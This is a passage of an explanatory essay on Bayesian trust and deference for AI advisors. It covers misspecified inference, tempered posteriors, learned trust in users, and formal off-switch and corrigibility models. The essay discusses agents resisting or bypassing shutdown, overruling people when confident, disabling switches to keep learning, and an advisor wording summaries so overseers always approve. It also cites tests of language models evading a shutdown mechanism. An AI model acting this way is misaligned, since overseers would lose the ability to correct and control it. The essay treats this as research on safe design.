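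The closest hypothesis in this sense may be a bad one to act on. Suppose an advisor checks a user's past answers and considers only two reliabilities, 0.4 and 0.99, when the user is right 80% of the time. Although 0.99 is numerically closer to 0.8, it implies one mistake in 100 answers, and this user makes one in five. Its divergence is therefore 0.43, compared with 0.33 for 0.4. After 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the evidence favors 0.4 by about 12,000 to 1. When this user says B in the four-option example, the advisor raises its credence in B to 0.33 and keeps A, although the true reliability would justify 0.75. If the advisor had used 0.99 instead, it would have chosen B, the better answer.

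The same problem arises when the user repeats an answer. If the advisor treats each "it's B" as independent evidence, its credence in B approaches 1 as the user keeps repeating it, whatever the right answer is, because the hypothesis that B is correct best predicts the repetition.

An advisor can also become nearly certain of one hypothesis when all its hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a reasoner who thinks a fair coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If an advisor assumes the same two reliabilities for a user who is right half the time, then after 100 checked answers there is about a three in four chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of them. A small surplus of right or wrong answers is enough, because each extra one multiplies the odds by 4. If the user is right 60%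 of the time, the advisor will eventually settle on 80%, the closer hypothesis, but after 50 answers there is still about a one in ten chance that it does not yet favor it.

Even a posterior centered on the right value can be too narrow. Suppose an advisor estimates how common a side effect is from 300 patient reports, without knowing that 100 patients each reported three times. Its estimate is right on average, but its 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 74% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/3 widens the interval by the right amount. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that misspecification can push an interval's actual coverage arbitrarily far below its stated level, as Wu and Martin explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

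### A case where the posterior does not settle

Grünwald and van Ommen found that when none of the hypotheses is true, a Bayesian posterior can stay away from even the closest one for a long time. They generated data in which an outcome depended on four of 50 possible predictors, and gave a Bayesian program models that used from none to all of the predictors. Every model assumed the same amount of random noise in every observation. In fact, about half the observations had no noise, with every predictor and the outcome equal to zero, and only the rest were noisy.

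The closest model used the correct four predictors and described their effects correctly. Standard Bayes favored models with many more predictors. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its squared error averaged about three times that of the closest model. It recovered only with far more data, and it needed even more with 100 possible predictors. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayes performed very well.

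Although the noiseless observations fit the correct model perfectly, no single model on the list could describe data that were exact at zero and noisy elsewhere. A mixture of complicated models could, because their predictions nearly agreed at zero and differed elsewhere. The mixture gave high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred, so Bayes' rule kept it, even though its average prediction was poor. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore consider standard Bayes fine for someone who only wants good probabilities for the next observation, as measured by log score, but not for someone who wants accurate point predictions or a reliable estimate of those predictions' error.

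Their repair, SafeBayes, tempers the likelihood and uses the data to choose the exponent:

1. List some candidate exponents from 1 down to nearly 0.
2. For each one, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Draw one hypothesis at random from that posterior, and record the average penalty it would receive for predicting the next observation.
4. Choose the exponent with the lowest total penalty.

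The third step distinguishes the method from ordinary Bayesian model selection, which scores the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. SafeBayes instead uses the average penalty for a hypothesis drawn at random, which is 1.20. It therefore penalizes a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree, and in these experiments it chose exponents well below 1. It performed far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly worse in the same experiment when the assumption was right.

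Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble and that someone would need to study whether real data do the same. An advisor might face a similar problem if it learned from a patient survey in which half the entries were zeros left by default. An experienced statistician would look for such entries and remove them, which is a better remedy than any exponent on the likelihood.

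### Choosing how much to discount

One way to set the exponent is to give it a prior and infer it with Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of this and found that it discounted the data far too little, because the calculation relies on the same faulty model that the exponent is supposed to correct. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, agree that the exponent cannot be estimated jointly with the other unknowns from the same data. They hold out part of the data to learn which exponents work, and they distinguish exponents that give good predictions from those that give good estimates of the model's parameters. For an advisor, the held-out data could be past conversations whose answers have been checked.

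Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker's matches the amount the posterior learns from the data to what it would learn if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues' matches the spread of the posterior to that of a method based on reweighting the data. Syring and Martin's tries different exponents on resampled data until 95% regions contain the target 95% of the time. Wu and Martin tested all four on simulated data. In one test the model wrongly assumed constant noise. In another, it used the wrong curve to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. With 400 observations and the most severe misspecification, the nominal 95% regions contained the true value this often:

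| Method | Wrong noise assumption | Wrong curve |
|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 95% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 84% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 69% | 24% |

Syring and Martin's method did best on the first problem, which is unsurprising because they designed it to achieve this percentage. Martin is also a coauthor of the comparison. On the second problem every method failed. The percentages were between 73% and 75% with 100 observations, and they got worse with more data. The posterior was centered on the wrong value, and an exponent mostly changes how wide the posterior is, so additional data only narrowed it around that value.

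Wu and Martin then stopped using the curve and scored each threshold directly by how many patients it misclassified. With this change, Syring and Martin's method reached 96%, but SafeBayes reached only 62%. An advisor that misunderstands its users should therefore look for a better account of how they come to say things before adjusting an exponent.

An automatic method for choosing the exponent can also ignore the data. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposed using the smallest exponent at which data simulated from the fitted model look acceptably similar to the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proved that in a standard regression model with normally distributed noise of unknown size and an uninformative prior, the result of this check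 depends only on the exponent, the number of observations and the number of predictors. The method then usually picks the smallest exponent available. In Le's simulations, its 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a method that used held-out data. An advisor tuned this way would discount what the user says without evidence that the user is unreliable. Le's proof does not cover the complex language model for which Zafar and Nicholls reported good results.

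The choice of exponent matters most when data are scarce. Lee and colleagues note that with enough training data, predictions from a posterior tempered by a fixed exponent hardly depend on the exponent's value. By contrast, *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exponent that shrinks as data accumulate effectively reduces the sample size, so the reasoner learns about as much from 10,000 observations with an exponent of 1/100 as it would from 100 observations without tempering. When one user makes a handful of claims in a conversation, there is little enough data that the exponent clearly matters.

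### Learning whom to trust from what they say

Instead of assuming a reliability, an advisor can treat it as another unknown and update it along with the answer. Suppose the user is equally likely to be a good judge with r = 0.7 or a guesser with r = 0.25, and says B. The advisor's prior for B is 0.20, which gives these probabilities:

| Kind of user | Says B if B is right | Says B if B is wrong | Says B overall |
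|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Guesser | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The advisor's credence in B rises from 0.20 to 0.40, but the probability that the user is a good judge falls from 0.50 to 0.47, because a guesser is slightly more likely than a good judge to give such an unexpected answer. If the advisor had started with a credence of 0.05 in B, that credence would have risen to 0.125 and the probability of a good judge would have fallen to 0.34. With these four options, the advisor's trust in the user rises if its initial credence in the option they name is above 0.25 and falls if it is below 0.25.

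The advisor's estimate of a user's reliability affects how much weight it gives that user's later answers. Suppose two users both say B on a second question, where the advisor again has credence 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. On an earlier question, the first user chose an answer to which the advisor had given 0.50, which raised its probability that this user is a good judge to 0.62. The second user chose an option to which it had given 0.05. The first user's answer now raises the advisor's credence in B to 0.46, and the advisor adopts B. The second user's answer raises it only to 0.34, and the advisor stays with A. This difference is reasonable if the advisor's earlier credences were sound, but if they were not, the advisor has learned to give more weight to users who share its mistakes.

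*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two general models of this kind, both proposed by philosophers. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, so a source is at worst uninformative. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows any reliability from 0 to 1, so a source can also be "anti-reliable", or wrong more often than chance, in which case its word is evidence for the opposite. Suppose two advisors both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a source then says "yes". An advisor who estimates the source's reliability at 0.7 raises that probability to 0.7, while one who estimates it at 0.3 lowers it to 0.3.

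People also judge a source by what it says. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants read claims from different sources, such as a nurse or a drug addict saying that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants lowered their opinion of a source after it made an unexpected claim, and gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable.

Olsson's model takes a shortcut that makes the order of the evidence matter. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give its two steps for a yes-or-no claim. If p is the current credence and t is the average of the possible reliabilities, then after the source affirms the claim:

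- the odds of the claim become the old odds × t/(1 − t)
- the weight on each possible reliability x becomes proportional to the old weight × [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)]

Each step is a correct use of Bayes' rule for a single report. But the model then stores the credence and the reliabilities separately, and discards the information that the source is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. Suppose a source affirms a claim five times and then denies it five times. The source was right five times out of ten whether the claim is true or false, so an advisor that started at 0.5 and kept track of the connection between credence and reliability would end at 0.5.

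Under Olsson's two steps, with an average starting reliability of 0.67, the advisor's confidence in the claim ends at about 0.79. The early affirmations make it confident in the claim, so it treats the later denials as evidence that the source is unreliable. If the denials had come first, its confidence would have ended at about 0.21.

### Simulations of agents who learn trust

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow used Olsson's model to test whether learning trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate than assuming a fixed reliability. Von Sydow and colleagues summarize the results for isolated agents that each received ten reports. Agents that learned trust did about as well as agents that always assumed a reliability of 0.66, and somewhat worse when the source was much better than chance. Neither kind coped with sources that were usually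 wrong, although Olsson's model allows for them. Learning trust was somewhat better when the agents' priors matched how often such claims were true. CoMSES Net's *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the page for one of the simulation programs, reports that the strategy can help if background knowledge is accurate enough but fails systematically under unfavorable conditions.

A fixed guess about sources' reliability does well because an agent that correctly assumes its sources beat chance will eventually approach the truth, provided their reports are independent. But its confidence can be badly wrong before then. Suppose sources are right 55% of the time, and 55 out of 100 affirm a claim while 45 deny it. A credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.88, but an agent that assumes the sources are right 66% of the time will raise it to 0.999. An advisor needs calibrated confidence whenever the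 stakes vary, so being as accurate as the alternative is a weak recommendation for either method.

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) put 30 to 90 agents in a network, where each received occasional evidence about a single claim and could tell its neighbors what it believed once it was confident. Every agent had an isolated "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but heard nothing from other agents. Letting agents learn how much to trust their sources, instead of fixing that trust, made little difference to average accuracy but made groups more likely to split. The paper counted a group as polarized if at least one agent had a credence above 0.999 and another had one below 0.001. Polarization never occurred among isolated agents with fixed trust, but it did among those that learned trust, and more often when agents could communicate.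 Learning trust and communicating could reinforce each other, and their combined effect grew with the size of the network.

In von Sydow and colleagues' simulations of networks of 50 agents, agents that learned how much to trust each other approached the truth faster at first than agents with fixed trust. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that learned trust had split into camps. Each camp treated the other's reports as signs of unreliability, and eventually as evidence for its own view.

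Comparison with the shadow agents shows that communication caused the extra polarization in these simulations, since everything else was the same. The agents also had no loyalties or wishes that could have biased them, so the results show that people or machines can polarize while trying only to be accurate. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real life. The agents consider one yes-or-no claim, give no reasons, and treat their neighbors' reports as independent even when those neighbors have been listening to one another. Hahn and colleagues make this last assumption because the full calculation would be too hard, so some of the polarization may come from the shortcut rather than from learning whom to trust. The network also consists of equals, whereas an advisor with millions of users hears from all of them and influences them in return.

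The risk is most plausible for an advisor that remembers its users. Two copies could start with the same credences, talk to different users in their first week and end up trusting different groups. A developer could test for this by giving several copies the same conversations in different orders and comparing their answers.

### Checking users against known outcomes

An advisor can avoid judging users by its own opinions if it later learns the right answers. In the example with a good judge and a guesser, the user's answer of B lowered the advisor's probability that the user is a good judge from 0.50 to 0.47. That probability rises to 0.74 if the advisor then learns that B was correct, and falls to 0.29 if it learns that B was wrong. The 0.47 is the average of these two figures, weighted by the advisor's credence of 0.40 that B is correct. An advisor that updates its trust using only its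 own beliefs is therefore estimating what a check would show, and a bad prior makes that estimate inaccurate. Checking the answer avoids this problem because a user gains as much trust for being right about something the advisor thought unlikely as for being right about something obvious.

Hahn and colleagues compare this method to testing a new pregnancy test on many women and recording how often it is right. The outcomes have to become known, as with the Bayesian controller described earlier, and the questions have to recur. The method therefore can't be used for a single disputed event, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy, or for a witness who testifies only once. Von Sydow and colleagues add that it treats the final observation as certain, although observations can also be wrong. For an advisor, a reliable record that the patient recovered may still be a poor check on whether the treatment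 worked.

An advisor should estimate a user's reliability from checked answers when they are available. For cases without such checks, the simulations give some support for using a fixed estimate from similar users with checked answers, but little support for lowering it each time the user disagrees. Any estimate has to come from the same kind of question, because a user who has been right about drug doses nine times out of ten may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a patient will be happier in a care home.

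## Deference to overseers in formal models

An advisor can estimate how often its overseers are right, just as it does for users, and treat an order to stop as evidence that it was about to do harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several colleagues have argued that this gives a Bayesian system a reason to accept correction even if no rule requires it. Their models describe an agent that can act on its own, so some of the results don't apply to a system that only gives advice.

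### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model an agent whose only goal is to benefit an overseer, although it is unsure what the overseer wants. The agent has a plan and three options:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the overseer
- propose the plan and wait, so that the overseer can approve it or switch the agent off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

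The overseer knows what the plan is worth but can't give the agent a full description of their preferences. An overseer who never errs approves every good plan and stops every bad one, so waiting for the overseer's decision is never worse for the agent than acting without asking or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem, since the overseer's decision is free evidence about the plan. A lightning strike that switched the agent off at random would provide no such evidence, so the agent would have no reason to stay exposed to it.

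Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive formulas for any belief and any error rate. Here they give:

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

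Deferring beats acting only if e is below 1 − p, which means that the overseer must be less likely to err than the agent thinks it is itself. (Deferring must also beat switching off, which requires e to be below p.)

| Agent's credence p that the plan is good | Act | Defer, e = 0 | Defer, e = 0.02 | Defer, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
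| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

With a perfect overseer, deferring is the better choice in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 4 units to 0.1 as the agent grows more confident. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, the agent stops deferring once its credence p passes 0.9. At p = 0.95, it would still treat the overseer's objection as evidence and lower its credence to 0.68 by Bayes' rule. But the plan would still look worthwhile, so the agent would rather not give the overseer a veto.

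The agent defers more when it sees a risk of disaster. Suppose it is 95% sure that its plan is good, a good plan gains 10, and the overseer misjudges plans 10% of the time. If a bad plan loses 10, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so the agent acts. If a bad plan loses 100, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 8.05, so the agent defers. This protects the overseer only if the agent knows how bad the outcome could be.

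Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of an override

Responsiveness is the average increase in the overseer's chance of approving a plan for each extra unit of the plan's value. An override is a decision by the overseer against the agent's best guess. The agent defers more readily when it is uncertain and when the overseer's decisions closely follow the plan's value. Sometimes it should not defer at all. In one example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation can lead an overconfident agent to overrule a competent adult.

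A designer could strengthen deference by making the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this made the agent less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. This supports Bayesian credences as a target for usefulness, though a designer who cares most about deference might aim for more uncertainty and accept some loss of value.

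### Obedience and a wrong model of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person values. The robot then takes the action that is best according to its estimate of those values, even if the latest order was different. If its model of the person is correct, a Bayesian robot does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. The eventual benefit is greatest for people who make many mistakes, although the robot learns more slowly from them.

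The robot needs to know how error-prone the person is. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.8 that a patient would prefer treatment at home, and the patient asks to go to hospital. If the robot thinks patients express such preferences correctly 90% of the time, its credence in home treatment falls to 0.31 and it obeys. If it thinks they do so only 70% of the time, its credence falls to 0.63 and it keeps the patient at home.

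A robot that used maximum likelihood would ignore its prior and adopt whichever preferences make the orders most probable, so it would send the patient to hospital in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove a more general result for people whose probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. If the maximum-likelihood robot misjudges how noisy their choices are, all the values it infers are multiplied by the same factor, and the best option stays the same. The same mistake may change what a Bayesian robot does. The maximum-likelihood robot also follows the person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on inferred preferences would.

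Here a cruder method is safer than exact Bayesian reasoning because it has no prior that could outweigh the person's request. But this protection covers only mistakes about how noisy the person's choices are, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors don't follow such a simple pattern.

The problem is worse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose its model includes only survival and cost, and a patient orders a treatment that is worse on both because it can be given at home. Neither feature explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer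 who isn't sure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would have led it to take the same action. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so a robot that often fails keeps obeying. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

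### Errors that an order to stop cannot fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which an agent learns from people and still ignores them. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the first example, the agent can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent values the bad outcome at +54.

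Even if the faulty agent learns the person's preferences perfectly, it values the plan at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it goes ahead whatever the person says. The person loses 50 units in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than they can gain in all the others. An off switch doesn't help if the agent can choose whether to obey it, because the agent values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54.

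If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can order the safe option and shut down any agent that starts the risky plan instead. This earns 1 unit in 90% of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will take a route to its goal where nobody can shut it down, if one exists. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound agent shut down, so the agent achieves nothing. A reward equal to what the agent would have earned by continuing is unreliable, because the agent will still avoid the switch if doing so earns it even a small extra benefit.

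A wrong prior can have the same effect as the sign error, even if the agent applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In the case with values of +10 and −10, suppose the plan has a 0.5 probability of being good, but the agent's credence that it is good is 0.999. If the overseer errs 5% of the time, the agent expects 9.98 from acting and 9.49 from deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 4.5.

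Carey also shows that an agent can pass Milli and colleagues' test and still be dangerous. If the agent's model of the world treats shutting down and carrying on as the same action, it will seem to predict every order correctly during the test but will later carry on when someone tells it to shut down. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, because the switch is meant to work when other parts of the system have failed.

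### The problem of fully updated deference

Assistance games are models in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't know at the start. In one such model, the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the overseer's preferences only from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider this a basic flaw in the approach and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

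Suppose an agent is ordered to shut down when it has two theories of what people want and considers them equally likely. An outcome is worth 1 if it fits the true theory and 0 if it doesn't, so guessing now has an expected value of 0.5. Shutting down is better, with an expected value of perhaps 0.7, because people know what they want, even though they are less capable than the agent. But if the agent stays on and learns which theory is true by studying people before it acts, the expected value might be 0.95. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

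That would do little harm if one of the theories were true. An Astral Codex Ten post describes an AI that assumes people want paperclips and is unsure only about the color. When people try to shut it down, it asks their favorite color, then fills the universe with red paperclips. More generally, learning usually makes the agent more confident, and it stops deferring once it thinks it is less likely to err than the overseer. If its model is misspecified, it can reach that point while badly wrong.

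Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself a plan, so the agent should ask permission unless it is certain that observing is harmless. If people refuse, their refusal is evidence that observing does harm. This argument works only for an agent that thinks such harm is possible and trusts people to recognize it.

Russell also argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true one a probability of zero, and that designers should avoid such priors. He adds that even if the prior excluded the true preferences but included others that would deliver 99.9% of the value, people would probably be much better off than without the AI's help. Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop learning before it is certain. It does so when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the theories it still considers possible. He expects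 any learning rule that people can now write down to end up far from real human values. Russell's figure of 99.9% also assumes that a small error in the theory leads to a small loss. The previous section's example of a user who is right 80% of the time shows that acting on the hypothesis that best predicts people's behavior can work out badly.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning human values would be easier to write than the values themselves. Russell compares this to writing a correct algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that such a rule would be progress toward an AI that never needs correction, but says it would not make an AI accept correction if the rule is wrong. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

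Defenders of assistance games can also argue that an AI with a sound prior would resist shutdown only when resisting was good for people, much as a loving parent ignores a toddler's angry orders. But people most need an off switch when the prior is unsound, and Yudkowsky has the better argument about that case. Russell's replies support the more modest claim that an agent unsure of what people want will ask questions and avoid drastic steps while it learns.

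### Later work on the guarantee

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that deference can fail even if the agent's prior is reasonable. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matches her preferences, asking first is worth 40.5 on average. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

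At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her is worth 39.7 to the assistant. Asking her and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because the assistant would book no matter what she said. Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to listen to people, but the agent can still ignore what they say.

Neth also doubts that every AI agent will value free evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse it, as may agents with credal sets. An agent may also refuse it if it recognizes that it could update incorrectly, as any agent with limited computing power should. Switching from exact Bayesian reasoning to approximations or ranges of probability therefore gives up the guarantee. Exact reasoning preserves the guarantee only if the overseer's signals are never misleading.

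Approximate reasoning may still preserve much of the deference in practice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, as theory predicts, because a robot with no uncertainty has nothing to learn from a fallible person's decision. Robots that used any of three approximations to the Bayesian posterior sometimes deferred, and their decisions were similar. Developers can therefore preserve some deference by giving a robot even a rough measure of uncertainty.

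Benavoli and colleagues also find that deference is fragile when asking reduces the payoff. In the case with values of +10 and −10, deferring to a perfect overseer at p = 0.95 is worth only 0.5 more than acting. If the overseer's time is worth more than that, the agent will act without asking.

Forcing people to choose can make them look less reliable than they are. A patient who can't rank a longer life against staying at home may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot that expects a complete ranking will interpret such reversals as irrationality. At p = 0.85, raising the estimate of e from 0.1 to 0.2 would end deference. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers,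 and propose preference models that let people say neither option is better.

An overseer can also make a bad decision because it lacks information the agent has. Suppose a safety board gives a plan a 0.4 chance of being good and would reject it, but the agent has seen a laboratory result that raises the chance to 0.9. Acting is then worth 8 and deferring is worth 0, even though the board reasoned perfectly from what it knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that agents with private information sometimes avoid shutdown even when they are helping perfectly rational people. Letting the agent and overseer exchange limited information can help, but in some cases it makes the agent defer less.

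Other approaches to deference don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to satisfy human preferences, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference from a small set of separate utilities. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown order absolute priority, so that no benefit from the task could outweigh it. Such a priority violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory but is compatible with coherent credences.

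### From agents to advisors

In these models, the weight a coherent agent gives an overseer's decision depends on its prior and its estimate of the overseer's reliability, either of which can be wrong. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a plan will defer to an overseer who errs 5% of the time, but an equally coherent agent with a credence of 0.999 will not. Coherence alone therefore does not make an agent safe. Calibration helps more because it limits how often a confident agent is wrong. However, overseers tend to intervene in unusual cases, and an agent that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on those.

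Some of these dangers are smaller for an AI that only gives advice. It can only propose a plan and wait, which is the recommended behavior in the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but a system limited to conversation has no direct way to do that.

Advisors also face conflicts that the models leave out. The off-switch game has one overseer, and the agent aims only to satisfy that overseer's preferences. An advisor has both users and overseers, who may want different things. In Benavoli and colleagues' basic game, people have no reason to deceive the robot because it shares their goal. But a patient who wants a drug that the hospital restricts may well have a reason to deceive the hospital's advisor.

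Overseers may also depend on the advisor for their information. The off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows what the plan is worth regardless of how the agent describes it, but a safety board that reads only the advisor's summary lacks that independent knowledge. Suppose an advisor shares the goal of the agent in the game, gives a plan a credence of 0.95, and thinks the board errs 10% of the time. Its expected payoff is 8.5 if it writes an even-handed summary. If it could word the summary so that the board always approved, its expected payoff would be 9, the same as acting without permission. The board could still reject the plan but would never have a reason to. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a pharmacist review a random sample of cases without seeing the advisor's summary.

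## The case for and against deliberately stubborn priors

A developer who doubts that an advisor can judge its users and overseers correctly may want to make it hard to persuade. People use "stubborn" to describe several ways of doing this. With an extreme prior, the advisor starts with a credence so low or so high that ordinary evidence barely moves it. A source discount doesn't change the prior but gives less weight to evidence from certain sources, such as anonymous users. A fixed rule limits what the advisor does but lets its credences follow the evidence.

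Suppose a user wants a medical advisor to agree that a patient can safely take double the usual dose of a drug. The advisor's evidence supports a credence of 0.10. The user sends a series of arguments, and the advisor judges each one twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so each message doubles the odds. A blood test from the hospital's records could also support the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 100. The developer could set the prior at 0.001, temper only the user's messages by raising each one's likelihood ratio to the power 1/4, or forbid the advisor to recommend a double dose without a pharmacist's approval.

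| Design | Credence at the start | After 10 messages | After 20 messages | After the blood test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Extreme prior | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| Source discount | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fixed rule | 0.10 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |

The advisor with the fixed rule ends up as convinced as the ordinary one but still sends the patient to a pharmacist. The advisor with the source discount is persuaded more slowly by the user's claims but gives the blood test full weight. The advisor with the extreme prior is hard to persuade with either the user's claims or the blood test, although nobody had a reason to distrust the hospital's records.

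### Delay and Cromwell's rule

An extreme prior only delays a persistent persuader. If each message doubles the advisor's odds on a claim, ten messages multiply them by 1,024. That raises a credence of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, to about 0.51. If the prior were a thousand times smaller, the persuader would need only ten more messages. To stay below 0.5 after 100 messages, the advisor would need a prior of less than one in 10^30.

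No evidence can change a credence of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against using a prior of 0 or 1, except for statements that are logically true or false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, you can put the chance that the moon is made of green cheese at one in a million, but if you put it at zero, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind. Starting from one in a million, samples a billion times more probable on a cheese moon would raise your credence to 0.999.

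Evidence cannot change a prior of zero, whether or not the developer was right to set it. If the advisor gives zero credence to a drug interaction that turns out to be real, no trial result will raise that credence, and an overseer will have to retrain the advisor or edit its priors directly to correct this.

### Evidence that a persuader has chosen

The main reason to want a stubborn advisor is that users can choose or forge what they show it. For example, a seller might present three studies in which a supplement beat a placebo. If a study has a 0.8 chance of a favorable result when the supplement works and 0.2 when it doesn't, each favorable study has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three independent ones have a combined ratio of 64. But the seller may have run 20 studies and picked three favorable ones. A useless supplement would produce at least three favorable results out of 20 about 79%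 of the time, and one that works would almost always do so, so the ratio is then only about 1.3.

The advisor doesn't need to know which kind of seller it is dealing with. It can average over both possibilities, and with a prior of 0.10 it gets these results:

| Chance that the seller picked from 20 studies | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 33 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.42 |
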